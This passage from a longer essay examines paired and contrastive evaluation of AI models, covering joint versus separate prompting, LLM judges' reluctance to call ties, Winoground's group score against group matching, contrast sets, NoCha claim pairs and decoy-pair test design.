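Nguyen and Rosseel therefore also compared how far the ratings dropped from one spelling to the other. People rated "See you tomorrow" 60.5 points more formal than "See you 2morrow", but the drop was smaller for a likely typing error. The simple rule's correlation with these drops was about zero, while GPT-5's rose from 0.166 with separate prompts to 0.524 with joint ones. The joint prompts therefore helped GPT-5 reproduce the size of the effect as well as its direction, though some of this improvement may have come from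 their being more like what people had seen.

In other cases, the model should ignore the difference. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English and a version of each in Standard American English with the same meaning. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. An unbiased model should give both versions the same rating, so these are equivalent pairs with ratings in place of yes/no answers.

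The models generally rated the African-American English versions lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones, and the gaps were larger when both versions appeared in one prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, the average difference, relative to how much the differences varied between pairs, grew by 52%. Several Llama models showed bias in the same direction, but showing both versions together didn't consistently increase it unless the prompt also named the dialects.

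Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the same ratings. This reduced the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to side-by-side ratings. A model that passes a test in one format may therefore fail it in the other.

The two studies are consistent. Nguyen and Rosseel report the same increase in differences between side-by-side ratings in their own data. Joint presentation makes a model respond more strongly to any difference between the items. This helps when the difference should affect the answer, as in a contrastive pair, and does harm when it shouldn't.

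Research on models that judge other models' responses also supports this. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) made pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, which they confirmed with automatic checks. One response in each pair had a more assertive, wordy or flattering style. The researchers told the judges to consider only the instructions, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

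When four open models scored the responses separately on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave both responses the same score in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases. When they saw the responses together, they chose a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of cases, even though the prompt offered that option. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since two good responses can both score 7 even if the judge slightly prefers one. But a judge that could recognize equal responses should still have chosen a tie more often.

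In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took the response that a judge had originally ranked lower and rewrote its style without changing its content. The judge switched its preference to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when comparing the two directly, but only 9% of the time when scoring them separately. The researchers combined results from both orders of the responses, so a preference for one position is unlikely to explain this. They left GPT models out of the experiments partly because those models strongly favored one position.

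A judge's preference between two responses may also be unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two responses differed by only 0.19 points on average on a ten-point scale, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. Neither judge's scores significantly favoured one set of responses. When the same judges had to choose between the two responses, they often named a different winner if asked again.

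### Judging separately before comparing

Showing both responses in one prompt doesn't always make judgments worse. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares joint and separate presentation on two sets of human-judged response pairs. In each LLMBar-Adversarial pair, one response follows the instruction, while the other looks more impressive but doesn't follow it. MT-Bench contains ordinary responses from various models.

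They also tested a combined method called PREPAIR. The judge first writes an assessment of each response in a separate prompt. It then receives both responses with both assessments and chooses the better response. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human ones.

| Judge | Adversarial: separate | Adversarial: together | Adversarial: PREPAIR | MT-Bench: separate | MT-Bench: together | MT-Bench: PREPAIR |
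|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

All four judges did better with separate scores on the adversarial pairs and with direct comparison on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 36.1% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually favored the misleading responses. A fifth judge, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with separate scores on both collections.

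The judges often chose a response after identifying its flaw. Jeong and colleagues asked for written reasoning before each verdict and read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts. Of these explanations, 64 accurately described what was wrong with the worse response.

On the adversarial pairs, PREPAIR recovered most or all of the accuracy that the first three judges in the table had lost through direct comparison. GPT-4o had lost only 1.9 points and regained 0.3. To find out why, Jeong and colleagues also had judges write the same kind of assessments while seeing both responses. GPT-4o-mini scored only 68.7% this way, about the same as with ordinary comparison, so its gain came from assessing each response alone. GPT-4o scored the same whether it assessed the responses separately or together.

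One could try the same method on pairs of functions. A model would first describe possible flaws in each version separately and then compare its descriptions. This might keep the model from relying on an obvious difference such as length, although the results for responses may not carry over to code.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out why a model scores higher with joint presentation, a tester would have to change one thing at a time. The same pairs of flawed and repaired functions could appear in four conditions:

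| Condition | Functions in the prompt | What the prompt says about the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | One | Nothing |
| Separate, with base rate | One | Half the functions in the test are flawed |
| Joint | Both, in each order | The labels may be the same or different |
| Joint, with hint | Both, in each order | Exactly one function is flawed |

The model should give a label for every function in all four conditions, so the tester can calculate item accuracy and pair accuracy from the same answers. The wording, the settings and the number of attempts should otherwise stay the same.

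The second condition is included because the hint contains two pieces of information. The first is that half the functions are flawed, which could make a model that flags almost everything more selective. The second is that the two labels in a pair must differ, which a model can use only if it sees both functions. Comparing the two conditions that show the functions separately measures the effect of the first piece alone.

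The difference between the plain separate and joint conditions then measures the effect of seeing the other function in the pair. Some of that difference could come from the longer prompt, so the tester could also show each function with one from an unrelated pair. If accuracy rises only when the two functions are versions of each other, the gain probably comes from seeing the repair directly.

Adding the hint to the joint condition may raise pair accuracy further. If item accuracy stays the same, the model is probably just guessing which item gets which label in pairs it would otherwise have labeled identically. If item accuracy rises too, the hint has led the model to use information that its labels without the hint didn't reflect.

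The joint condition without the hint also needs *decoy pairs*, which are equivalent pairs whose correct labels match. The tester mixes them in with contrastive pairs so that a model can't count on the answers being different. Both functions should be flawed in half of the decoy pairs and safe in the other half. A tester could make a decoy pair from a real function, taken before or after its repair, and a copy with a harmless change. Decoy pairs don't belong in the condition with the hint, because they would make the hint false.

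The table gives the expected scores for four ways of guessing in the joint condition. "Right in both orders" means the guesser labels both functions correctly each time the pair appears.

| Way of guessing | Item accuracy, contrastive | Pair accuracy, contrastive | Contrastive pairs right in both orders | Pair accuracy, decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip for each function | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 25% |
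| Opposite labels, at random | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Flag the first, clear the second | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Flag both | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

All four ways of guessing have the same item accuracy on the contrastive pairs, but they differ in the other columns. If half the pairs in the test are decoys, each gets 25% of all pairs right, so giving opposite labels is no longer an advantage.

The decoys must look like real repairs. If every contrastive pair has an added check and every decoy has only a renamed variable, a model could learn to tell the two kinds apart from that difference alone. Some decoys should therefore add a check that doesn't affect the flaw. A model that always treats the longer function as the repaired one would then get those decoys wrong.

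The tie results from Tripathi and colleagues suggest that many models would do badly on decoys. Their judges rarely rated two responses as equal even when they were, and a model shown two versions of a function might likewise label one as flawed and the other as sound.

Suppose a model gets 20% of contrastive pairs right with separate prompts and 80% with joint ones, in both orders. If it also gets 75% of the decoys right, seeing the two versions together has helped it recognize which functions are flawed. If it gets only 10% of the decoys right, it can usually tell which of two versions is worse, but not reliably whether either has a flaw. That could still be useful for reviewing a proposed change to a program, when both versions are available, but it would be much less useful for searching existing code, where there is no repaired version to compare.

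## Scoring with the knowledge that each item has one match

Winoground, the image test whose paired captions differ only in word order, has 400 examples. In one of them, the captions are "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug", and each fits one of two pictures. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the task as matching the captions to the pictures, but the models it tested receive only one picture and one caption at a time. The model returns a number for how well the two fit, so each example produces four numbers.

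Thrush and colleagues calculate three scores from these numbers. An example counts toward the *text score* if each picture gets a higher number with its own caption than with the other caption. It counts toward the *image score* if each caption gets a higher number with its own picture than with the other picture. It counts toward the *group score* if it meets both conditions. If choosing a caption for one picture counts as an item, the two pictures form a contrastive pair and the text score is pair accuracy.

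If the numbers are random, the chance level is 1/4 for both the text score and the image score, the same as for coin flips on any contrastive pair. The group score requires four correct comparisons, but they overlap, because each number is used in two of them. All four are correct exactly when the two correct combinations have the two highest numbers. Six pairs are equally likely to be the highest two of the four numbers, so the chance level is 1/6. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding*, gives the chance level for the group score as about 1/16, which would be right only if the four comparisons were independent.

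In 2022 the best model had a group score of 14.5%, below chance, while people scored 85.5%.

### A correct match that fails the group score

Here are four invented numbers for the mug example:

| | "there is a mug in some grass" | "there is some grass in a mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a mug in grass | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Picture of grass in a mug | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, so the example passes the text score. But the second caption scores 0.31 with the wrong picture and only 0.25 with the right one, so the example fails the image score and the group score. The correct matching still has the higher total, 0.34 + 0.25 = 0.59, against 0.31 + 0.22 = 0.53 for the swapped one.

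*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) would count this example as correct. Under its *group matching score*, an example passes if the correct pairing of pictures and captions has a higher total than any other one-to-one pairing. Two pictures and two captions can be paired in only two ways, and random numbers favour each equally often, so the chance level is 1/2. With three of each, it would be 1/6, while the chance level of the group score would drop to 1/60.

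An example that passes either the text score or the image score always passes the group matching score, because adding the two inequalities that either score requires gives the inequality between totals that group matching requires. Switching from the group score to group matching therefore never lowers a model's result.

### How much of the gain remains after correcting for chance

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and several smaller models, including versions of SigLIP and CLIP. SigLIP and CLIP convert pictures and captions into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. On Winoground, switching from the group score to group matching raised GPT-4.1's result from 69.75% to 91.38% and SigLIP-B16's from 10.25% to 67%.

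Part of each rise comes from the higher chance level. A standard correction rescales a score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

corrected score = 100 × (score − chance level) / (100 − chance level)

| Model | Group score | Corrected | Group matching | Corrected | Gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 63.7 | 91.38% | 82.8 | 21.6 | 19.1 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | −7.7 | 67.00% | 34.0 | 56.8 | 41.7 |
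| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | −11.3 | 60.00% | 20.0 | 52.8 | 31.3 |

About 88% of GPT-4.1's gain remains, 73% of SigLIP-B16's and 59% of CLIP-B16's.

The negative values suggest that the correction doesn't suit the smaller models. It assumes that a guesser's four numbers are independent, but a guesser could instead give one picture a higher number than the other for both captions. That guesser would never pass the group score but would get half the matchings right. If we use this guesser's group-score chance level, which is zero, the corrected gain is 13.0 points for GPT-4.1 and 23.8 for SigLIP-B16. SigLIP-B16 clearly has some relevant ability, since it matched 268 of the 400 examples correctly and guessing would get about 200.

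Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result above human performance on Winoground. However, the human figure of 85.5% is a group score. People had a text score of 89.5% and an image score of 88.5%, so they passed at least one of the two tests on 92.5% of examples (89.5 + 88.5 − 85.5). Their group matching score must be at least that high, which is slightly above GPT-4.1's group matching score.

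### Training on the test examples

Zhu and colleagues also show how to turn a group matching score into an equal group score, using a procedure called SimpleMatch. It picks the matching with the higher total for each example, then trains the model further until it fits those choices. The model then passes the group score on the examples it matched correctly and fails on the others. The training only makes the model memorize its own choices, so the improvement comes entirely from the matching rule. Because the two scores are equal, they report the original models' group scores beside group matching scores for their own methods.

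SigLIP-B16's ordinary group score is 10.25%, but Bhattacharya cites its 67% as a group score. The same paper reports an ordinary group score of 62.8% for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, so a reader could easily mistake SigLIP-B16 for the better of the two.

The other procedure, Test-Time Matching, does change which matchings the model scores highest. The model matches all the test examples, and the procedure keeps those where the two matchings' totals differ most, usually 15% to 30% of them. It trains the model on these matchings as if they were correct, then repeats the process, requiring a smaller difference each time, until it covers more than 90% of the test. It doesn't use the answer key. After up to ten rounds, SigLIP-B16's group matching score rose from 67% to 72.5%.

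This gain of 5.5 points is about a tenth of the gain from changing the score. It doesn't depend on changing the score, because the procedure also helped on tests with one picture and several captions, where the two scores are identical. But the model that scored 72.5% had trained on the test's own pictures and captions, and it may not do as well on new ones. The researchers also chose some starting thresholds because they gave better results, which could make the gains look slightly larger.

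### What a high-scoring picture can hide

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score systematically underestimates what models can do. In the mug example, the model scores the right caption higher for both pictures, but the group score misses this because the first picture gets higher numbers with either caption. Thrush and colleagues had already noticed signs of this bias. Most models had a group score of zero when both pictures came from the same photo series, and they took this to mean that the models always chose the same picture regardless of the caption, or the same caption regardless of the picture.

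Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, the most detailed reply so far, separate each of the four numbers into parts:

number = average ± picture effect ± caption effect ± match effect

The picture effect raises both numbers for one picture and lowers both for the other, and the caption effect does the same for captions. The match effect raises the numbers for the correct combinations and lowers them for the wrong ones. In the mug example, the average is 0.28, the picture effect is 0.045, the caption effect is zero and the match effect is 0.015.

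An example passes the text score if the match effect is larger than the caption effect, and the image score if the match effect is larger than the picture effect. It passes the group score if the match effect is larger than both. Group matching only requires the match effect to be positive, so 0.001 would be enough, however large the other two effects are.

Anudeep and Poddar's results for one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, show how far apart the scores can be. The last column uses the correction for chance given above.

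| Score | Chance level | Result | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 25% | 31.0% | 8.0 |
| Image | 25% | 11.25% | −18.3 |
| Group | 16.7% | 9.0% | −9.2 |
| Group matching | 50% | 64.5% | 29.0 |

This model failed the image score on 355 examples, but in 213 of them (60%) the correct matching had the higher total. For the other four models Anudeep and Poddar tested, the share was between 61% and 65%. They conclude that most of these failures come from the picture effect.

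Some of those 213 correct matchings must be luck. We can correct for lucky guesses as the net score does, by subtracting the 142 failures that the model matched incorrectly. This leaves 71 examples, or 20% of the failures, in which the model had real knowledge that the image score missed. Zhu and colleagues are right that there is hidden ability, but there is less of it than one would infer from the raw scores.

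Anudeep and Poddar also remove the picture effect by taking out the part of each picture's representation that reflects what the two captions have in common. This doesn't change which caption scores higher for any picture. They prove that the group score then equals the original text score, so this model's group score rose from 9% to 31%.

The 33.5 points between 31% and 64.5% come from 134 examples in which both pictures score higher with the same caption. Anudeep and Poddar show how such an example can pass group matching. The first picture scores 0.4 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other. The second scores 0.2 with its own caption and 0.3 with the other. The example passes because the correct pairing totals 0.6 and the swapped pairing totals 0.5, even though the second picture scores higher with the wrong caption.

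Pair accuracy is designed to catch these same-answer failures. Group matching can give credit for them because it requires the two captions to have different matches, much as a prompt can include a hint that the two answers differ.

### A user with one picture

Someone who has only the second picture and wants to know which caption fits it will get the wrong answer. Group matching corrects the mistake by using the first picture and the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one picture, neither of which this person has.

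Researchers who work on image and video search raise the same objection. In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) criticize methods that match all the test searches to the stored items one to one, because a real search system has to answer users as they arrive. *Balance Act* (2023) also rules out methods that need to see other users' searches. In a search system, the picture effect is also a fault in itself, because a video that gets high numbers with everything will appear in the results of many searches where it doesn't belong. Bogolin and colleagues found that a few videos did this in all the systems they examined.

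They reduced the problem by comparing each video with a stored collection of other searches. But on Winoground, a similar correction with a fixed collection of captions raised the CLIP model's group score only from 9% to 9.75%. Anudeep and Poddar also estimated what the captions have in common from those that best fit each picture. The score rose to 14.5% with two captions but fell below 9% with sixteen. Most of the improvement to 31% therefore depends on knowing the exact alternative caption in the test.

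Zhu and colleagues dropped the groups and matched all of Winoground's pictures to all its captions at once. SigLIP-B16 matched 44.38% correctly. They point out this is far above its group score of 10.25%, but we can learn little about word order from the comparison, because a model that always found the right pair of captions for a picture and then guessed between them would get 50%. The matching also still depends on each caption belonging to only one picture.

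Judging one picture with one caption in isolation can be unfair. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, found examples with a caption that fits both pictures, or neither very well, so that the answer is clear only when both pictures and both captions are visible. One Winoground caption reads "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them". In one picture a child looks at people through a magnifying glass, and in the other the child is just holding it. All ten people who judged this caption said it fitted both pictures, which is a reasonable answer, but it made them fail the group score. They preferred the right picture for the other caption, "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass", so they would have passed group matching.

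Whether the group score underestimates a model depends on which ability we want to measure. If the ability is matching two captions to two pictures, which is how Thrush and colleagues describe the task, group matching is the better measure and the group score is too strict. The text score measures whether a model can choose the right caption for each picture, and the image score measures whether it can choose the right picture for each caption. The group score measures whether every correct combination scores higher than every wrong one, so that a single cut-off could separate them.

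Even the group score is a lenient test of whether a model can classify a single caption as true or false, because the cut-off can differ between examples. Ranking the correct item higher is easier than judging each item against a fixed cut-off, as with the probes that ranked pairs of functions.

Researchers have kept using the group score since Zhu and colleagues criticized it. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats it as the main measure. Anudeep and Poddar recommend reporting the text score beside it, because a method that raises the group score but leaves the text score unchanged hasn't improved the model's choice of captions.

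## Whether answering both items correctly shows understanding

Many designers of paired tests treat a correct pair as evidence of understanding. Gardner and colleagues argue that their all-correct score is closer than ordinary accuracy to what researchers mean by "language understanding". Elazar and colleagues also think that a model which gets every item in a group right has probably understood them better. The argument has two premises:

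1. The two items in a pair differ only in the detail that the test is about.
2. A *shortcut*, which is a cue that predicts the correct answer without the ability the test should measure, gives the wrong answer to at least one of them.

If both premises are true, a model that answers both items correctly has either used the tested ability or guessed. Random guessing gets both answers right on about 25% of yes/no pairs, so the argument holds for a score well above that on many pairs, but not for any single pair.

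Pairing is supposed to prevent a model from answering both items correctly by relying on superficial cues. A cue in the shared text suggests the same answer for both items, so it must be wrong for one of them, as with Winograd's twin sentences. Only a cue in the text that differs can lead to both correct answers, and a careful edit should leave no such cue.

### Models and people on contrast sets

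In one widely used dataset, the words "sleeping" and "cat" almost never appear in items where the second sentence follows from the first, so a model can do well by treating those words as a sign that it doesn't follow. If an edit keeps the word "cat" but changes the correct answer, that rule fails on one of the two versions. This is why Gardner and colleagues asked dataset designers to keep their edits small.

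A program that analyses grammar failed in a similar way. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program had scored 95.7% on a standard grammar test, but it got both versions right in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it favoured one of the two words and almost never changed its choice to suit the rest of the phrase. An ordinary test would probably miss this, because the same three words, such as "demanded talks with", rarely occur in it twice.

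The altered items might just be harder than the originals. To check, researchers who hadn't written the altered items answered at least 100 original items and one altered version of each, for four of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | People, original | People, altered | Model, original | Model, altered | Model, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
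| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for and against claims) | 91.5 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Quoref (who or what a passage refers to) | 95.2 | 88.4 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 76.0 | 73.0 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |

People's scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points and the models' by 4.6 to 15.2, so added difficulty explains only part of the models' drop. People were scored on single items, but those scores limit how many pairs they could have failed. On the film reviews, people must have got at least 88.2% of pairs right, while the model, BERT, got 77.8%. BERT's pair score is about the lowest that its two item accuracies allow, so in nearly all the pairs it failed, it misjudged only one version of the review, giving both versions the same label.

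These results, from models available in 2020, are good evidence that many shortcuts fail on pairs, but weaker evidence that a model which answers both items correctly has understood them. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because nobody can write every possible edit. A model that answers correctly when two dogs become three may still fail when "twice the number of dogs" becomes "three times the number of dogs".

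### Claims about recent novels

NoCha, the test with 1,001 pairs of claims about novels, is closer to what most people would call a test of understanding. In a sample of 121 of these pairs, 47.9% required reasoning about the whole book.

One pair from NoCha is about Nusis, a character studying a key found in a wooden chest. The true claim is that she can't work out what kind of portal the key opens, and the false claim is that she can. One of the models that Karpinska and colleagues tested rejected the true claim on the grounds that the key hadn't come from the chest. Its response to the false claim, which mentions the same chest, didn't include this objection. The model got no credit under pair scoring, though item scoring would have given it credit for its answer to the false claim.

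In 2024, several model generations ago, GPT-4o got 55.8% of pairs right. People did much better. New readers of six of the books agreed with 148 of 152 labels. If those claims formed complete pairs, the readers got at least 72 of 76 pairs right, or about 95%.

GPT-4o's answers still depended on the difference between the claims. It labeled 77.5% of true claims and 75.9% of false ones correctly, and got both right in 344 of the 617 pairs it attempted. These figures imply that it reversed the labels in only 15 pairs, so when it gave the two claims different labels, it was right 96% of the time. It failed on the other 258 pairs because it gave both claims the same label.

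One experiment suggests that GPT-4o did not recognise the true claims from their wording alone. The model received only five excerpts from each book, averaging 285 words, which a search program had selected for their relevance to the claim. On about 350 pairs that all the commercial models attempted, its pair accuracy was 28.9%, compared with 58.2% when it had the whole book.

That is close to the chance level of 25%, but GPT-4o wasn't guessing. Over all 1,001 pairs, with the excerpts, it got both answers right in 28.2% and both wrong in only 4.5%. Its score was low mainly because it called most claims false. Either the excerpts or the wording of the claims may have helped it tell them apart. A better test for cues in the wording would leave out the book and make the model choose the more plausible claim in each pair.

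*SagaScale* (2026), another test about novels, does test models without the books. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.4% of the questions correctly without the books and 79.6% with them. Correct answers to questions about novels can therefore depend almost entirely on having the text, although this result has no bearing on the wording of NoCha's claims.

Some of NoCha's pairs may not satisfy the first premise. The six commercial models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical novels, 46.8% for contemporary ones and 38.8% for speculative fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely more on general knowledge when a story is set in the real world. If so, one claim in a pair may seem more plausible than the other even to someone who hasn't read the book. Speculative novels were also longer on average, but length can't explain the whole pattern, because historical novels were longer than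 contemporary ones.

### What removing the picture can show

Testing a model with part of the input removed is informative only if the two items still differ. In *Beyond Correct Answers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 48 pairs in which the claim stays the same and the photograph changes. The claim might be that a cup is to the left of a bowl, which is true of one photograph and false of the other. When they replaced both photographs with the same gray image, the two items in each pair became identical, and five of the six models scored exactly 50% by item and zero by pair.

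Ma and colleagues point out that even a perfect model would score zero without the photographs, because the two items would be identical. This does guarantee that a cue in the claim's wording can't produce a correct pair by itself.

With the photographs, Qwen2-VL got 72.9% of pairs right, GPT-4.1-mini 65.1%, GPT-4o 35.4% and LLaVA 15.6%. The first three clearly used something in the pictures, while LLaVA's item accuracy wasn't reliably above 50%.

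GPT-4o's results also show how removing an input can mislead. When it received no image, it rarely replied in the required format, and Ma and colleagues counted such replies as errors. Its item accuracy with the photographs was 65.6 points higher than with no image, but only 15.6 points higher than with the gray image.

*NaturalBench* (2024) uses two photographs and two questions in each group. Each question has a different answer for each photograph, and the two questions have different answers for the same photograph. A model gets full credit only if it answers all four combinations correctly.

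This prevents a model from exploiting questions that nearly always have the same answer. In MME, an older test, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is yes 97.5% of the time. The NaturalBench researchers trained GPT-3.5 on the questions and answers from half of each of six older tests, without the pictures. On the other halves, it scored well above chance and sometimes matched a vision model that had trained with the pictures. The same kind of training didn't raise it above chance on NaturalBench.

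People scored above 90%, and the vision models in the study, including GPT-4o, scored at least 50 points lower. The models often gave the same answer for both photographs. Part of the gap may exist because the researchers looked for photographs that two earlier models had matched to the wrong captions.

The photographs in a group also differ in many ways, so the first premise is only roughly true. If the question is whether it is raining, and people are carrying umbrellas only in the rainy photograph, a model that only detects umbrellas will answer correctly for both photographs. Testing the model without the photographs wouldn't reveal this, because the umbrellas would be gone too.

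### Cues that survive pair scoring

A model can get both items right by recognising a pattern, even if it lacks the ability the test is meant to measure. This can happen in three main ways, and each needs its own control.

| How the model gets both items right | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The edit leaves a cue in each item | "Repaired" suggests a roof and "removed" suggests a tree | Remove shared text that a person would need |
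| The model has memorised the pair | The trophy and the suitcase | Write new pairs |
| The model compares the two items | One function has an extra check | Add decoy pairs or check explanations |

The first example comes from *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, by the journalist Ananya. A tree crashes through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. Training text describes many more roof repairs than tree repairs, so "repaired" suggests the roof. If "removed" also suggests the tree, a model can get both right without using the fact that the tree fell on the roof. Requiring both answers to be correct doesn't rule out this shortcut, because the cue word changes along with the correct answer.

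Elazar and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model that had been trained on WinoGrande, a large collection of sentences similar to the Winograd sentences. On the Winograd sentences, it answered 89.71% of individual items correctly and got both items right in 79.41% of pairs.

They then deleted both nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. In another condition, they kept only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun ("because it is too large"). People shouldn't be able to answer either version reliably. The table shows pair accuracy, which would be 25% by chance.

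| Test | Complete sentence | Nouns deleted | Pronoun part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd sentences | 79.41% | 40.35% | 33.88% |
| Winograd sentences without obvious cues | 79.09% | 34.41% | 25.00% |
| WinoGrande | 58.45% | 31.05% | 22.34% |

The second row leaves out sentences in which people had noticed that the wording gave away the answer. The model still got 34.41% of the remaining pairs right without the nouns, so some cues were too subtle for people to notice. This contradicts the second premise, because the cues in these pairs favour the correct answer for both items.

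The cues probably don't explain most of the model's score. If the model used them to answer some pairs correctly and guessed at random on each item in the rest, it would need the cues to answer about 20% of the pairs to score 40.35% on the fragments. With the complete sentences, it got another 39% of the pairs right. But the 20% could be too low, because deleting the nouns may also remove cues that depend on them, and the fragments are unlike anything the model trained on.

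The figures from Elazar and colleagues don't fully support their further conclusion that, without special training on such sentences, all the models they tested perform at random. The best model, ALBERT, got both items right in 20.83% of WinoGrande pairs, which is below chance, but it got 58.68% of individual items right. It therefore got both items wrong in only about 3.5% of pairs, far fewer than random answering would produce. ALBERT usually made the same choice for both items, but when its choices differed, they were mostly correct.

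### Memorised pairs

RoBERTa may have memorised the trophy sentences. It chose the right noun for both twins even when the nouns were removed from the text, and again when it saw only the part with the pronoun. People hadn't noticed any cue in the sentences, and a trophy and a suitcase can each be large or small. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model had seen this famous example during training. They also note that GPT-3's training text included some of the Winograd questions. Pair scoring gives little protection against memorisation, because a model that has seen both sentences with their answers can memorise both.

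The control is to write new pairs the model can't have seen. Karpinska and colleagues chose 63 novels from 2023 and 2024, plus four classics, and kept most of the pairs private. According to a copy of the project's web page, *Genie Lamp A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, they added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024.

New pairs may still resemble the ones a model trained on. *CLIPPER* (2025) describes training models on artificially generated claims about books. A model could learn from them how the generator usually makes a true claim false, without memorising any particular pair. The CLIPPER researchers tested their models on 1,000 pairs of their own and on NoCha, where people wrote most of the claims. A model that improves on both has probably learned more than how the generator makes claims false.

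### Using the fact that the answers differ

*SciTrue* (2026) describes a system for checking claims against tables and figures in scientific papers. The claims come in pairs, one true and one false. A combination of several models got 73.0% of pairs right on the development data. Adding the rule that exactly one claim in each pair is true raised this to 93.5%.

The rule helped because the models could usually identify which claim was better supported. Like group matching on Winoground, it doesn't help someone who has only one claim to check.

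A version of the system that also used the order of the claims' identification numbers reached 94.9%, because the numbering revealed some of the answers. In another run, a single model appeared to score 99.4%. The researchers found that the answers in its file had been produced using a hidden label linking the two claims in each pair, and that a default answer had been filled in whenever a request failed. Very high pair scores are therefore worth checking for information that the model shouldn't have.

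A tester can add decoy pairs, in which both items have the same correct answer, and can also ask the model to explain its answers. A model that prefers one claim only because of its position should have trouble citing the evidence that makes the other claim false.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

In NoCha, the model explains its reasoning before giving a label. Three of the researchers read the explanations for 293 claims about seven books they knew. When the label was correct, the explanation contained an error in 16.9% of cases for Claude 3 Opus, 21.7% for GPT-4o, 28.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 45.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and 65.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

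Sometimes an error in a model's explanation undermines its correct answer. In one false claim, a character called Owen is Trey's cousin and becomes involved in solving a mystery. The claim is false because Owen is Sonya's cousin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled it false, but accepted that Owen was Trey's cousin and wrongly objected that he wasn't trying to solve the mystery.

Other errors are harmless. Claude 3 Opus correctly accepted a claim that two characters had the same dream, but was wrong about who rescued one of them. The percentages above therefore overstate how often a model was right for the wrong reason.

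These figures are for single claims. If faulty explanations occurred independently among GPT-4o's correct answers, both explanations would be free of errors in about 61% of the pairs it answered correctly. Counting only those pairs would lower its pair accuracy from 55.8% to about 34%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 69 correct labels and treats harmless errors as failures.

Some researchers make the explanation part of the score. *VulInstruct* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that searches past security flaws for rules that safe code should follow, such as checking that a server's certificate matches the server's name. To get credit for finding a flaw, the system had to label the function correctly and give reasons consistent with the known flaw. GPT-5 checked those reasons against the public description of the flaw and the programmer's repair.

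The system got 17.2% of PrimeVul's pairs right under this rule, and its best competitor got about 13%. Other systems have reached 40% when only the labels counted. But those systems also work differently, so the gap doesn't measure how many of their correct labels were lucky guesses. The judge can also make mistakes.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compares the same models' scores on yes/no answers alone and on answers with explanations. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 51% to 23% when it also had to explain its answer, and OpenAI's o3 dropped 10 points. The seven best models scored very high either way, so yes/no scoring exaggerated their ability much less.

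A correct explanation isn't conclusive evidence of understanding either, because a model may produce a plausible reason that had little influence on its answer. An explanation is more informative if each step can be marked right or wrong on its own. As Ananya reports, Nouha Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 to multiply and then checked its intermediate results. Some of its final answers were right even though the steps before them were completely wrong, which the researchers took as a sign of memorisation.

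### Whether recognising a pattern can be part of understanding

One reply is that the test should measure knowledge of some of these patterns. Builders repair roofs, and people usually have fallen trees removed. These are facts about the world, and most people would use them to understand the sentence about the storm. If a model has learned the same facts from text, it seems wrong to dismiss its answer as a trick.

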